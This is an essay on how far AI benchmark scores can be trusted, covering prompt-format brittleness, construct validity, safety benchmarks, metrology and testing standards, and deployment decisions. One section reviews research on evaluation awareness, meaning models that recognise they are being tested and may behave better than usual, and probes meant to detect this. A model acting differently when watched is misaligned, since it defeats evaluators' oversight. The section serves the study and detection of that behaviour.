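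Kane's account fits the table of claims best because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. But it doesn't help much in deciding what mathematical reasoning is, which is why Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's describing what a valid measurement would be and Kane's describing how to argue that a measurement is valid.

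### Objections to the argument

Format also affects scores on tests of people. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of spatial ability on which a habit of marking many figures as similar caused part of the variation in scores. On another test, of skill in interpreting data, a preference for answering "probably true" over "certainly true" strongly affected scores. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. So if any format effect made a test worthless, psychologists would have to discard much of their work. But format effects are still a problem for benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl treated such effects as limits on what a test can show, and the effects on models can be enormous, whereas few pupils would drop from 65 to 20 percent because of stray characters at the edges of an exam paper.

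A low score may also come from a prompt that fails to bring out an ability the model has. If so, Qwen's 65 percent reflects what it can do, and its 20 percent shows that the padding interfered. This argument supports claims about what a model can do, since a model can't get 65 percent of written mathematics answers right by luck, but it doesn't support claims about what the model will usually do. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the best results came from answers that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but would probably fail them on a given attempt. The highest score can also overstate ability. Llama-2-7B reached 66 percent on MMLU when the right answer was always option A, but this isn't evidence that it had knowledge its other scores missed.

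A more serious objection, to premise 1, is that coping with varied wording may be part of the ability. The GSM8K paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning. If an evaluator counts reading comprehension as part of the ability, a drop in score after rewording correctly measures a weakness. Cronbach and Meehl saw that disputes like this have no neutral answer. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't.

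But if this objection is right and coping with varied wording is part of the construct, a test that presents every item in a single wording leaves out part of what it should measure, a flaw psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend adding reworded questions to GSM8K. The objection is also more convincing for paraphrases than for five quotation marks. Understanding a paraphrase is plausibly part of solving word problems, but ignoring the quotation marks is at most part of being a dependable product.

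Romanou and colleagues attribute the high prompt variance on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, in which case the benchmarks' design is not at fault. The idea is untested, but the reasoning is sound for comparisons between models. Suppose that differences in knowledge once contributed 96 to the variance in models' scores, and that formats suiting some models better than others contributed 4. Knowledge then accounted for 96 percent of the variance. If today's best models know nearly the same things, knowledge's contribution might fall to 4 while the format's stays at 4, so knowledge would account for only half, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. The benchmark would still separate a weak model from a strong one, but saturation would make it invalid for comparing two leading models, because a small gap between their scores would be weak evidence of which knows more.

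### How often designers give evidence of validity

All of this assumes that someone already had reason to think the benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent came with any evidence of construct validity, even though a designer's suggestion that the tasks captured users' intentions could count as evidence. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but experts contest almost half of those definitions, so roughly 59 percent of all the benchmarks have a contested definition or none. Only 35.2 percent included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the kind of evidence a nomological network requires.

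Some benchmarks also require answer formats that can make their scores brittle. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1 percent include items that require a structured answer, such as JSON, so a model can lose marks for the structure even when the content of its answer is correct. They advise testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model try again. Their figures cover papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The figures also depend on judgment, and agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that two experts read independently.

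A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, though nobody will know until someone checks. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from this review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. When Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K in detail, they judged it generally valid for performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they had doubts about extending the result to logical reasoning.

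### Benchmarks that agree because of their format

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made many of the missing comparisons. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They adapted an approach that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Two tests of the same trait should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). If tests agree mainly because they share a method, the method is contributing to the scores.

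Desai and colleagues found brittleness before their main analysis, when they compared their model rankings with Stanford's HELM results for the models and benchmarks that appear in both. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. HELM's prompts included solved examples and the team's did not. This is weak evidence by itself, because the comparison covered only three models, and with three models and no ties a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The team removed those four benchmarks and four saturated ones, which left 48 for the main analysis.

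Problems with validity remained. Benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe content detection often ranked models quite differently from other benchmarks with the same label, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. This doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, since larger models tend to be better at everything. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size.

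Desai and colleagues ran the most relevant test for brittleness, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They asked whether two benchmarks rank models more alike when they share a concept or a score format (multiple choice, written answers with exact matching, or written answers with a judging model). Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the team grouped formats only by whether they used a judging model, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Format mattered more either way, but the size of the difference depended on how the formats were grouped.

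Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, may partly reflect reasoning ability. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet it is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A developer could improve the score by making the model better at logic. Even if the score were identical in every prompt format, it could still be a poor measure of bias.

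OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, did better on this test. Its scores agreed far more closely with those from other benchmarks of the same behavior than with those from any group of ability benchmarks.

### A safety score that mixes several behaviors

People often read a model's score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, as a measure of how consistently the model refuses them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested that reading with Borsboom's criterion in mind. They used published results for 81 models and 398 requests from HELM Safety, a group of safety tests. If a single tendency to refuse produces the score, one number per model and some properties of each request should be enough to predict which requests the model refuses.

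The team fitted statistical models to 80 percent of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one number per tested model had a log-loss of 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72 percent. When each tested model had separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, this rose to about 77 percent (a log-loss of 0.258).

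The copyright items seem to be the main reason the total score doesn't measure a single attribute. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request. The estimated tendencies for direct requests and scenarios had a correlation of 0.785, while the tendency for copyright items had correlations of 0.451 and 0.603 with those two. Without the copyright items, separating the other two types improved prediction only slightly, from about 75 to 76 percent. These results are good evidence against reading the total as one attribute, but they don't show that models lack a general tendency to refuse harmful requests.

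The mixture can also distort comparisons between companies. When the team matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, they still differed on 13 requests. When the team matched them within each type of request, they differed on one. The matching may have hidden some real differences, because it used the same requests that the team was testing. The results also depend on how HELM scores HarmBench, and on the team's decision to count a response as safe only if two judging models both gave it full marks.

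This audit changed no prompts, so HarmBench scores would have the same fault even if they were perfectly steady. Three related datasets in HELM Safety have a different fault. Models pass 92 to 94 percent of their items on average, so these tests barely distinguish current models, though they may still distinguish weaker ones.

### A detector of tests that detected formats

Safety researchers worry that a model might recognize when someone is testing it and behave better than usual. To look for this evaluation awareness, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish real test prompts from real prompts in ordinary use, and concludes that the model represents the distinction internally.

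However, test prompts usually look like tests, so a probe could succeed by recognizing multiple-choice layouts. To separate the effects of purpose and format, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used prompts that combined each purpose with each format. Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

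| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Messages from chatbot users | Use | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the format every time. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. It would not have looked brittle in an ordinary evaluation, because it was almost perfectly accurate on prompts like those it had learned from and gave nearly the same results at every layer of the model that Devbunova examined. Cronbach and Meehl warned about this kind of consistency when they wrote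 that high agreement among a test's items may lower its validity. Items that share an irrelevant feature will agree because of it.

The better results in the last column are doubtful evidence that a probe can learn the real distinction, although Devbunova takes them as a sign that it can. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a test, so the second probe may have learned to recognize the four sources of its training data instead. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although those prompts are meant for testing. The experiment casts doubt on the method behind the earlier finding, but it does not directly refute that finding because it used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

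Asking models directly gives a similar result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether conversations came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model reached 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, and the best result on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. But some internal signal may be real, because probes in the same study stayed above 0.98 when the team rewrote prompts in ways that pushed the models' own answers below chance.

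How well a probe works can also depend on the benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes on four benchmarks. One probe scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but its median across all four was 0.485, so testing it only on BBH would have made it look like an excellent detector.

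## What does measurement science require when a test turns out to depend on its conditions?

Most measuring instruments respond to something besides the quantity of interest. A steel tape measure grows by about 0.0115 millimeters per meter for each degree Celsius, so a ten-meter tape that is accurate at 20 °C is 1.15 millimeters too long at 30 °C. A builder who measures a wooden beam on a hot day can still use the tape. The builder can correct the reading, wait for cooler weather, quote a wider margin of error, or claim only that the beam is long enough to span a certain gap. If the beam must meet a half-millimeter tolerance, the builder may have to conclude that this measurement can't show whether it does. Evaluators who find that a benchmark depends on its prompts can respond in the same five ways.

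| Response | When it applies | Example with a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the instrument | The fault lies in the test, and someone can fix it | Replace a scorer that rejects correct answers |
| Control the condition | The test and the later use can share the same condition | Use one prompt template in both the test and the product |
| Widen the stated uncertainty | The condition will vary, and nobody can predict how | Add the variation between formats to the error bar |
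| Narrow the interpretation | The evidence supports the claim under some conditions only | Claim an accuracy for one template |
| Withdraw the claim | No version of the claim that anyone needs survives the evidence | Stop saying that one model reasons better than another |

Repair comes first where it is possible, because the other responses leave the fault in place. Widening the uncertainty suits readers who don't know which format they will use. If an evaluator tested one format that could just as well have been another, the two sources of error combine as

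$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{questions}}^2 + u_{\text{formats}}^2}.$$

With a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of questions and a standard deviation of 4 points between formats, the combined uncertainty $u$ is about 4.3 points. The 95 percent margin grows from about 3 points either way to more than 8. A reader who knows which format they will use should use the score for that format instead, because the wider margin includes variation between formats that won't affect them.

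### A warm micrometer and a warm rod

Metrology, the science of measurement, calls a condition such as the heat of the tape an influence quantity. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines this as a quantity that does not affect what is being measured but changes how the instrument's reading relates to it. One of its examples is the temperature of a micrometer, a tool for measuring small lengths, which distorts the reading when the micrometer is used to measure a rod. The rod's own temperature is not an influence quantity, because it changes the rod's actual length.

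Brittle scores can come from the test or from the model. If a scorer rejects correct answers, the error is in the instrument, as with a warm micrometer, and the evaluator should repair the scorer. If the model chooses a different answer after someone pads the prompt, its accuracy has really changed, just as a rod's length changes when it warms. Machinists account for this by defining the rod's length at 20 °C. Evaluators can likewise define a model's benchmark score as its accuracy with a stated prompt template.

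Whether padding counts as an influence quantity depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If it is accuracy, padding doesn't count, because it changes the accuracy itself. If it is mathematical reasoning, and reasoning doesn't depend on stray characters, then padding is an influence quantity even when the scorer works perfectly, because the model's answers are only an indication of its reasoning. An evaluator therefore has to define the quantity before deciding whether to narrow deployment or retrain the model, which is easy for accuracy and much harder for reasoning.

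Metrologists also specify rated operating conditions, under which an instrument performs as designed. A manufacturer might rate a laboratory balance for 10 to 30 °C and promise nothing outside that range. Reference operating conditions are usually narrower, and laboratories use them to test instruments or compare results. A leaderboard's shared template is a kind of reference condition. Benchmarks generally lack a rated range, meaning a statement of the formats across which a score stays within a given number of points. With one, a reader could see whether a bad result under heavy typos contradicts the benchmark's claims or falls outside them.

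### How chemists look for sensitivity before they rely on a method

Pharmaceutical laboratories have a more detailed routine. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and manufacturers together, publishes guidelines for the methods that check the content and purity of medicines. The 2005 edition of its guideline Q2 required laboratories whose measurements were sensitive to changes in conditions to control those conditions suitably or put a precautionary statement in the written procedure.

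The current revision, ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), moves most of this work earlier, so laboratories normally test robustness while developing a method, before the formal validation study. A companion guideline, published for the European Union as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), covers that stage and defines robustness as a method's capacity to meet its performance criteria during normal use. Chemists test it by deliberately varying the conditions likely to matter, which they choose from earlier experience and a risk assessment. For a method that separates a drug from its impurities in a stream of liquid, these might include the liquid's acidity, temperature and flow rate.

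A laboratory that finds its test is sensitive to a condition has to document the sensitivity and reflect it in the method's controls. It can fix the condition at one value, or establish a proven acceptable range by varying that condition alone. It can also establish a combined range for several conditions by varying them together. Regulators approve these values and ranges, and a manufacturer can then change conditions within an approved range without notifying them.

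Combined ranges would be useful for benchmarks too. In the visual tests by Rosenthal and colleagues, some models did worse because their tokenizers fused an opening bracket with the letter after it. An evaluator who varied the brackets only with numbered options, and the letters only without brackets, could have missed the problem.

Chemists also check the whole system whenever they use the method. In a system suitability test, they run materials with known properties, and the day's results are valid only if the system passes. AI evaluators could use such a check to catch faults like those that halved GLM-4.6's score with some hosts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) similarly recommends running a small exploratory set of questions to see whether a model's results roughly match published scores.

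The suggested size of that set, two to five questions, is too small to detect faults reliably. If a fault has cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 40 percent, the model will still get at least three of five questions right about 32 percent of the time. A check with 50 questions would almost always expose a fault that large.

Chemical laboratories also state the range of results over which a method works, a practice with no common equivalent in AI. For a method that measures the main ingredient of a medicine, this range typically runs from 80 to 120 percent of the declared content, so it includes values above and below those the laboratory expects. A benchmark designer could likewise state the range of accuracies over which the test separates models. Readers could then tell when leading models had become too good for the test to separate them.

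### Evidence for each use

Educational testing adds a requirement about purpose. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in their current form in 2014, call for a rationale and evidence for each way a score is meant to be interpreted for a given use. Anyone who wants to use a score in a way nobody has validated must justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence. A company that picks a tutoring model by its GSM8K score therefore can't rely on evidence that the benchmark tracks progress in research.

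*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that the Standards also call for evidence about a test's internal structure when people read a single total as a summary of ability. Evaluators need results for individual questions to check this structure. The paper proposes publishing those results with the original question, the exact text the model received and the model's settings. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in that form. Keeping the original question separate from the text sent to the model is particularly useful for studying brittleness because other researchers can see which format produced each answer.

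NIST is applying the same principle, that each purpose needs its own evidence. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) drafts a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

### Four steps from a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn the testing tradition into a procedure for benchmarks. It has four steps.

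1. Define the intended inference, including its scope and any smaller inferences that it depends on.
2. State the conditions under which each of these inferences would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against the conditions.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, then validate the new version in the same way.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, as an example. Computer vision researchers wanted to use a model's error rate on ImageNet to infer how well it would classify images in general. When another team recreated the test with new photographs, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim from error rates to rankings. This narrower claim doesn't always hold for brittle language benchmarks, since padding reversed the order of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B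 on GSM8K.

In the other example, a competition to predict what would happen in teenagers' lives, all 160 models did poorly. This result supports the narrow claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor. It does not establish the stronger claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families and left out things that mattered, such as one child's strong social network outside the family. When researchers resampled the test data for school grades, the top model changed more than half the time. This did little to weaken the narrow claim, which was about how poorly all the models did and not about which was best.

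To apply the procedure to a brittle mathematics score, suppose a company building a homework app has read that Qwen3-32B scores 65 percent on GSM8K.

The company wants to conclude that Qwen will solve about 65 percent of the word problems that pupils type into the app. For that, the score has to hold for other questions like those in GSM8K (generalization), and then for pupils' own questions, typed in their own way (extrapolation). The company doesn't need a further inference about mathematical reasoning in general, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization, so it can avoid the dispute about what reasoning is.

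**The conditions and the evidence.** The table combines the second and third steps.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model didn't train on the test questions | Doubtful, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 |
| There are enough questions | Good, since the full test has 1,319 and a standard error of about 1.3 points at this score |
| The scorer marks answers correctly | Unknown until people check a sample |
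| The score holds in the formats pupils will use | Mixed, because padding cut the score to 20 percent, but few pupils would add such padding |
| The questions resemble pupils' questions | Unknown, because the benchmark's questions are tidier than most messages |

If the scorer passes its check, the evidence supports only the claim that Qwen gets about 65 percent of GSM8K's questions right with the ordinary prompt. That is too narrow to be useful to the company, so it changes the conditions by having the app remove stray characters before a message reaches the model. It then draws 500 word problems at random from pupils' messages in a pilot, and teachers mark the model's answers.

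Suppose 58 percent are right. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the company can say that Qwen solves roughly 54 to 62 percent of such problems for pupils like these and with this version of the app. This claim is narrower than the original in some ways and more useful in others. The training condition matters less because the pupils' messages are new. The GSM8K score is now only a reason for choosing Qwen for the pilot.

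Judging whether 58 percent is good enough requires a separate inference, from the score to a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka require the decision rule to reflect the decision's benefits and drawbacks, to be fair to different groups and to have no harmful wider effects. The interpretation of a score can be sound even when a particular use of the score is not justified.

### Where the comparison with older fields breaks down

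Keeping test conditions fixed makes a chemical method dependable, but it can make a benchmark easier to exploit. An AI developer can adjust a model until it scores well under a published format, whereas a chemist can't train a tablet to do well in an assay. Teachers who coach pupils for exams cause a similar problem, but developers can change a model much more directly. One defense is to keep the questions private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI withheld the data for its 600-question chemistry benchmark because models overfit to widely distributed tests. An evaluator can keep some prompt formats private for the same reason.

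AI evaluators also lack reference materials. Under ICH guidance, laboratories validate their methods with materials whose identity and purity they have documented, so a chemist can compare a reading with a known value. Nobody has a model with a known amount of mathematical reasoning. Varying the format can show that a benchmark's results are steady, but it can't establish that they are correct.

A rated range is also harder to apply to prompts than to temperature. A balance that works at 10 °C and at 30 °C will almost certainly work at 20 °C, but prompt formats have no such order. When Su and colleagues tried different separators, a question mark cut GPT-4o's MMLU score to less than half its average, which no one could have predicted from good results with a comma or a line break.

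There is also no agreed population of prompts to sample from. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can directly test the usual statistical assumption that test cases come independently from one distribution. They also note that the scope of the claim determines which alternatives are relevant. For a general claim about a model, people can reasonably disagree about which prompts belong. The homework company's problem is easier because its pupils' messages are a population it can sample, at least until the pupils or their habits change.

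The comparison with chemistry also assumes that the thing being measured stays available long enough for its validation to be useful. Under ICH rules, changing a validated method may require partial or full revalidation, depending on what the change affects, and so may moving it to another laboratory. This is manageable when methods stay in use for years, but the ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were only two months apart. Evidence about how the first model responds to formats may not apply to the second, and a company that hosts a model can change its settings without announcing a new version.

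Benchmarks age quickly too. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the leading models well. The share was 42.9 percent even among benchmarks less than two years old. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend tying each evaluation to a fixed version of the model, which makes the record accurate but doesn't make the result last longer.

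These differences affect some of the five responses more than others. Evaluators can repair a scorer or narrow a claim much as a chemist would. A wider error bar is harder to justify, because its width depends on which formats the evaluator chose to sample. Controlling the format works well inside one product but less well on a public leaderboard, where developers can train their models for that format.

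### What NIST asks evaluators to do

NIST has drafted practices of this kind for language models in NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark to fit a stated objective, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The NIST center that wrote them has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

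No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have replaced the draft by early December 2026. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft. But evaluators are already treating the draft as established. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists it among existing statements of best practice.

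Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes and describes the parts of the NIST draft that concern prompts. The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and the use of sensitivity analyses, in which an evaluator varies a setting to see how much the result changes. It also notes that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though format can change the results. Its reporting guidance is that evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

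The Princeton researchers think the draft understates the problem. They tested 14 leading models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with real technical failures such as timeouts, yet still failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs and reworded prompts a basic part of an evaluation and to have evaluators report how much the results change. They describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, but their recommendation fits the evidence from other studies. If an evaluator discloses only that the error bars leave out prompt format, readers still don't know how much prompt format affects the scores.

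The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on their goal. To measure a model's best performance, they may adapt the prompt to it, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. To predict how a model will do in a product, they should use prompts like those in the product. In either case, they should record the templates, settings and model version, and check automatic scorers against human judgments on a representative sample.

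To keep prompt tuning separate from the final score, the guidance suggests starting with 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. On a small benchmark, this split makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, about 50 would be left for the final evaluation, and at 60 percent accuracy the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 6.9 percentage points. The guidance adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.

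The Network's guidance explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. It advises evaluators to define the ability they are measuring in advance, partly because the definition limits what they can later claim. But it has no procedure for an evaluator who follows all the advice and then finds the score falls 20 points under another reasonable prompt.

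## When should a brittle result narrow where a model is used?

If a model's score falls 20 points under another reasonable prompt, the evaluator can edit the report to narrow its claim, for instance by saying that the higher score holds for one prompt only. The company using the model can also narrow the deployment, by letting people use it only with that prompt or only for certain tasks. Narrowing the deployment takes more work, because software, rules or staff must keep the model within its limits, and some people lose a service they wanted.

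Narrowing the claim made for a model without narrowing its use can go badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that bereavement refunds were available after travel, contrary to the airline's policy. When the customer sued, the airline argued that the customer should have checked the answer elsewhere. In effect, it made a narrow claim for a chatbot that anyone could ask about anything. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

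Whether a narrower claim should lead to a narrower deployment depends on what errors cost. Let $f$ be the share of requests that the model gets wrong, $B$ the benefit of a right answer and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. If declining a request is worth nothing, answering is worthwhile when

$$(1-f)B - fL > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit on the error rate is 5 percent. If the harm and the good are equal, the limit is 50 percent, and a company could accept a good deal of brittleness without restricting any users.

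### Who writes the prompt

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 4 percent of messages that follow a certain template and on 20 percent of all other messages. An insurer uses it to sort claims, and its software puts every claim into the template, so the error rate is 4 percent. A public chat service uses the same model, but 30 percent of its users' messages don't follow the template, so its error rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the insurer can use the model for all its messages but the chat service can't, although the model is equally brittle in both. The chat service could still use it for the 70 percent of messages that follow the template if its software could recognize the rest and pass them to a person.

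A fixed template gives limited protection because it fixes only the words around the customer's text. In Brittlebench, runs of extra spaces throughout the text lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score far more than padding at the ends of the prompt did. An operator controls the ends of the prompt, but a scanned claim form could easily contain extra spaces. Software can remove these, but correcting typos is harder. The insurer also has to keep the same version of the model.

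A company can make an open chat more like a pipeline by offering a form with separate fields, stripping out stray characters, or using a second model to rewrite each message in the tested format. The second model will also make mistakes, so the company has to test both models together.

### Agents that receive reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much this matters for agents, and the Princeton University comment to NIST drew on an early version of their study. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models, the newest of which are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It scores them on twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety.

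The team tested agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service and changes bookings in a simulated database. The team used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified, because the other 24 contained errors. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording. GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 60 to 48 percent would score 0.8.

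Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. The team attributes this to the number of actions available. τ-bench's airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas a GAIA agent may start a different search and build on the mistake. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the benchmarks also differ in size and difficulty and the team ran each with only one scaffold. If the explanation is right, a company could make an agent less sensitive to wording by restricting what the agent can do, while still letting customers write as they like.

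The agents' tolerance of technical faults is less impressive than it looks. The team's program interfered with 20 percent of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success. All three retries fail for only 10.5 percent of those calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have seen a fault on about 2 percent of all calls.

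Narrowing by task can work only if an agent's results are consistent between runs. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, the team measures consistency as $(2p-1)^2$. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. An operator who can tell the tasks apart can restrict the first agent to the ones it completes, but no choice of tasks would raise the second agent's success rate. The models in the study had low to modest consistency, so real agents fall between these two.

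Another possibility is to use the agent's own confidence to choose which results go to a person. The team asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' ratings were modestly better than chance.

A company can also narrow an agent's autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers ask evaluators to say which use a claim is about. A company has to measure how much checking helps.

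### A legal-research assistant

Reynolds works through a case, with invented numbers, in which a firm does measure it. A Canadian law firm wants to use an AI application that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The firm is considering two types of request in Ontario employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The developer has reported that the underlying model scored high on a legal reasoning benchmark, but the benchmark supplied the legal materials, so it didn't test whether the model could find them.

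The firm freezes the application's components and draws 200 past requests of each type, none of which were used to develop the application. Before anyone sees the memos, two lawyers independently list the court decisions and other authorities each memo must cite. The application drafts every memo twice, once with ordinary search results and once after the firm places similar-looking but irrelevant cases near the top. The correct answer is the same both times. A memo is defective if it omits a required authority, cites a passage that doesn't support its point, or contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source.

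The firm sets its rule in advance. The evidence supports a use if the upper 95 percent bound on the rate of defects after review is below 3 percent and no final memo contains a dead citation. It rules the use out if the lower bound is above 3 percent or any final memo contains a dead citation. Any other result leaves the question unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound on the true rate | Dead citations | Result |
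|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

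The upper bound in the first row is the defect rate $p$ at which a result this good would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{200} + 200\,p\,(1-p)^{199} = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx 2.35\%.$$

A second defective memo raises the bound to 3.11 percent, just over the limit. The second row therefore shows only that 200 requests were too few to rule out a defect rate above 3 percent. It isn't evidence that irrelevant cases cause defects in the reviewed memos. The firm can collect more altered requests, but it can't tighten the bound for them by pooling them with the ordinary ones.

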